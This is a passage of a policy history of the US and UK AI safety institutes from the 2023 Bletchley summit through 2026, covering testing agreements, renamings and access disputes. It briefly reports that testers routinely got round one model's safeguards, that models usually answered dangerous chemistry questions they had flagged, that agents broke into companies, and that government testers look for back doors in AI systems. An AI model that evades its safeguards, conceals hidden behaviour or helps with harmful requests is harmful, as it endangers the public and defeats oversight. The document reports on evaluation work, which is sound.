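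The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutes for AI Safety* connected the new institutes to the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can still steer a technology early on, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. An institute that tests models early might give governments that knowledge while they can still act on it.

This is a good argument for building an institute but a weaker argument for delaying all regulation. It applies best to new dangers, such as help with biological weapons, for which reliable tests hardly existed. It doesn't apply to a landlord or insurer using a biased algorithm, because that harm was already familiar. It also leaves open what should happen when a system does badly on a test. The British government said that its institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, and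 admitted that evaluations might miss what a model could do. Elon Musk, speaking to reporters at the summit, was content with an "independent referee" that could at least "sound the alarm". But someone else would have to act on a warning, and in November 2023 that was usually the company that had built the model.

According to the chair's summary, several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested treating certain models as dangerous until their developers proved otherwise, or letting governments test models during training. The summit left these ideas for later meetings in South Korea and France.

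### What the summit agreed on testing

The Bletchley Declaration recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that its developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Its signatories also promised to support an international network of scientific research. But they set up no testing scheme, and Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the declaration would have no real impact on regulation. She thought Biden's order and the G7's code of conduct had more substance.

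The more specific agreement came on 2 November, in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It covered ten countries, including the United States and Britain, as well as the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Cuéllar wrote that China and other large developing countries had signed the commitment to test models before release, but China is not on the list for the testing statement, though it was a party to the declaration.

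The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators tested frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They planned to work towards common methods and eventually common standards, and to share results with countries where a model would be available, if they could do so securely. According to the chair's summary, the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Newsday (2023) reported that Sunak called this a "landmark agreement". But the published statement sets no deadline, pass mark or penalty, and leaves each government to act under its own laws.

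The statement bore on the dispute over leadership because it made each government responsible for testing models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies on the list were American, so most of the testing would fall to the United States. This gave Raimondo's institute a central part in the plan before it had tested anything. Britain could still test American models if the companies let it, and the statement recognised that countries where people used a model had their own duty to protect the public.

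Britain launched its own institute the same day, with the US AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore as its first partners. Raimondo said in the UK government's press release that the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sent warm endorsements. Germany was cooler, saying it was "interestedly taking notice". The British institute's first task was to prepare tests for the models that companies were expected to release in 2024. It started with priority access to new supercomputers and a team that had already been working for four months.

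## What became of the promises, 2024 to 2026

Raimondo stayed in office for a little over fourteen months after the speech. In that time her department set up the institute and the consortium, signed the agreement with Britain and brought friendly governments together to coordinate on testing. The Trump administration kept all of this going in some form after January 2025 but changed the purpose of the American bodies.

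### The institute and the consortium under Raimondo

In February 2024 Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. Kelly, a lawyer and White House economic adviser, had worked on the domestic parts of Biden's executive order. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on its AI Risk Management Framework, took charge of the technical side. In the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly said that the order's assignments came first, but she hoped to build "a long-term asset for the country and the world".

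Raimondo's AI Safety Institute got $10 million in March 2024, a small fraction of what Britain had given its taskforce. The administration asked for more, but congressional appropriators responded with cuts.

In her speech, Raimondo had left open whether the institute would test models itself. She settled this in May 2024, when she published the institute's strategy at the start of the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to Bletchley. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute planned to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluation and coordinate technical research. It had also opened a base in the San Francisco area, close to the leading developers, to recruit staff.

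The institute still needed developers' consent to test their models, and in August 2024 it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that the institute had finished testing one new model before its release. NIST and the institute had also published voluntary guidance on generative AI and dual-use models.

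Developers had also told the department about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, as the order required. In September the department proposed a rule that would make them report every quarter. In late October Biden signed a national security memorandum that gave the institute a central role in the government's testing of advanced models.

More than 200 organisations had joined the consortium by February 2024, and about 280 by October. That is a good response to an open invitation, though membership figures don't measure how much the members contributed.

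### The agreement with Britain

Raimondo and Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes on 1 April 2024. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she recalled that she had committed at Bletchley to a formal partnership and called the signing "the culmination of that commitment". She wanted the institutes to stay aligned as they developed tests and guidelines.

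UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* states that the institutes would test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. These plans were much more specific than anything Raimondo had said in 2023.

The partnership produced a public result within eight months. In November 2024 the two institutes shared preliminary findings from a joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assessed its biological and cyber capabilities, its performance on software tasks, and the safeguards meant to stop it answering harmful requests. According to TIME, both found that testers could "routinely" get round the safeguards, and noted that earlier research had shown the same weakness in other systems. Raimondo and Sunak had both argued for outside checks of this kind.

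### The network and Raimondo's later views

At Seoul, Raimondo also announced a plan for a network of safety institutes. It would build on arrangements the US AISI already had with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office. The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission.

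The network's members chose to work together on AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Governments and foundations put up $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The members described the network as a forum for technical expertise and did not commit to adopting common rules.

China was absent. At Bletchley, Raimondo had hoped for alignment "across the globe", but by the Seoul summit she wanted societies upholding "human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules on AI.

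Her view of what companies should do had also changed. At Bletchley she listed what developers had promised and what they had to disclose, without saying what should happen if a model did badly in a test. In San Francisco she told the delegates, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people." Companies made those releases, but she was now treating a bad test result as a reason to hold a model back. She also warned against advancing "as quickly as possible, just because we can". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further at the same event, saying that testing should be mandatory.

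Raimondo argued that safety creates trust, which speeds adoption and so leads to more innovation. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, and she may have been appealing partly to his incoming administration, though she had already made the same argument in Seoul in May.

### From US AISI to CAISI

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, which removed the instruction behind the reporting duty. The institute survived because the order did not mention it, but its position was uncertain. The administration left it out of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that, according to a draft press release, the renamed institute would keep largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries.

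On 3 June Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, announced that the institute would drop "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay inside NIST and act as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing, according to NIST (2025).

CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's explanation that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This describes the US AISI poorly, since it never had the power to censor or regulate anyone. Lutnick was more informative at an awards ceremony a week earlier, where he said that people wanted somewhere to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?", and that the government would not regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Raimondo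 could have agreed with most of that in 2023.

The new list of tasks also kept much of the old work. According to the science-policy organisation SSTI, CAISI would help write guidelines and voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

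The larger change was in foreign policy. Raimondo had hoped that shared research would lead to shared policy, but under Lutnick the administration told her former institute, now CAISI, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

CAISI nevertheless stayed in the international network. In December 2025 it hosted members in San Diego to discuss automated testing. That month the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. UK AISI said the new name reflected a commitment to "rigorous, evidence-driven approaches". NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. When the network met again in Seoul in July 2026, it had outlasted the US administration that founded it and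 served as a place for specialists to compare methods.

The consortium resumed work more slowly. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, called for new members and shifted its focus to "AI innovation and adoption". According to a question-and-answer page, it was due to return to full activity in August, which suggests it had done little for some time. FedScoop saw the change as part of a move away from safety and traced it to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. But one of the six new working groups covers chemical and biological security and another covers risks and impacts, so the consortium kept some of the subjects NIST had listed in 2023.

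### Classified tests and unpublished results

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a new way of testing frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A small group of national security agencies builds a classified set of tests and sets a threshold.
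2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Biden's order had required developers to report their own test results, while Trump's had the government run its own test, which developers could decline to take part in. The federation objected mainly that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

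Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration had completed the detailed framework by its August deadline, a few weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. The administration had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), so outsiders could not tell what a developer was agreeing to.

CAISI's own findings also became harder to see. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Hsiao wrote on 10 June 2026 that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). An Associated Press story on ABC News that November said that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

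The order to stop publishing seems to have applied mainly to results for leading American models, because other work still became public. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and NIST announced the assessment on its website. In 2026 CAISI also worked with UK AISI to assess the cyber capabilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and UK AISI published the results. Late in the year NIST was collecting comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Raimondo's institute had been best placed to examine the leading American models, and in 2024 it had been free to say that the safeguards on one of them were weak.

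### CAISSI

The body got its third name in October 2026. By the 12th, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had said at the end of September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), and Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) dates an executive order on the subject to that month. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the rest of the government followed, although some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate.

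The centre's tasks changed much less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats language from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines rival countries' systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour. The list does not include the concerns about discrimination and privacy that Harris raised in London.

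Some of the institute's work with companies continued under all three of its names. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It came from a February 2025 agreement with the US AISI. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Microsoft also made a new agreement with CAISI in 2026 and announced it, along with one with the British institute, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

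Its leadership was much less stable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

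Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could give the body more influence and perhaps more money. Its allocation was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

NIST's description of CAISI cites no statute establishing it, so the body still appears to depend on executive branch decisions. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the body more money and support.

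### The dispute over British access

Britain's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, depended on American companies for the models it most wanted to test. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said this had made other countries keen to learn from Britain, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada in a field that the United States and China dominated.

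In September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that the model was available only to certain US organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

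Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, "because they're American companies". The official said this policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, either American testers had already reviewed the models that Anthropic gave Britain before September, or the administration had applied the policy inconsistently. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

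The American position had some justification, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is dangerous to share widely before defenders have prepared. Governments had also agreed in the Bletchley testing statement that each country was responsible for models developed on its territory. But the 2024 memorandum was supposed to let the two institutes share access, and a British evaluation is less useful once the model is in use. Sunak had relied on the companies' willingness to cooperate, but the US government, an ally, had asked them to wait.

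The administration reversed the request within weeks, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story carried by The Straits Times, reports that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Reuters got no immediate reply from Trump's representatives or from either company. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which brought back a narrow version of the compulsory disclosure he had ended in January 2025.
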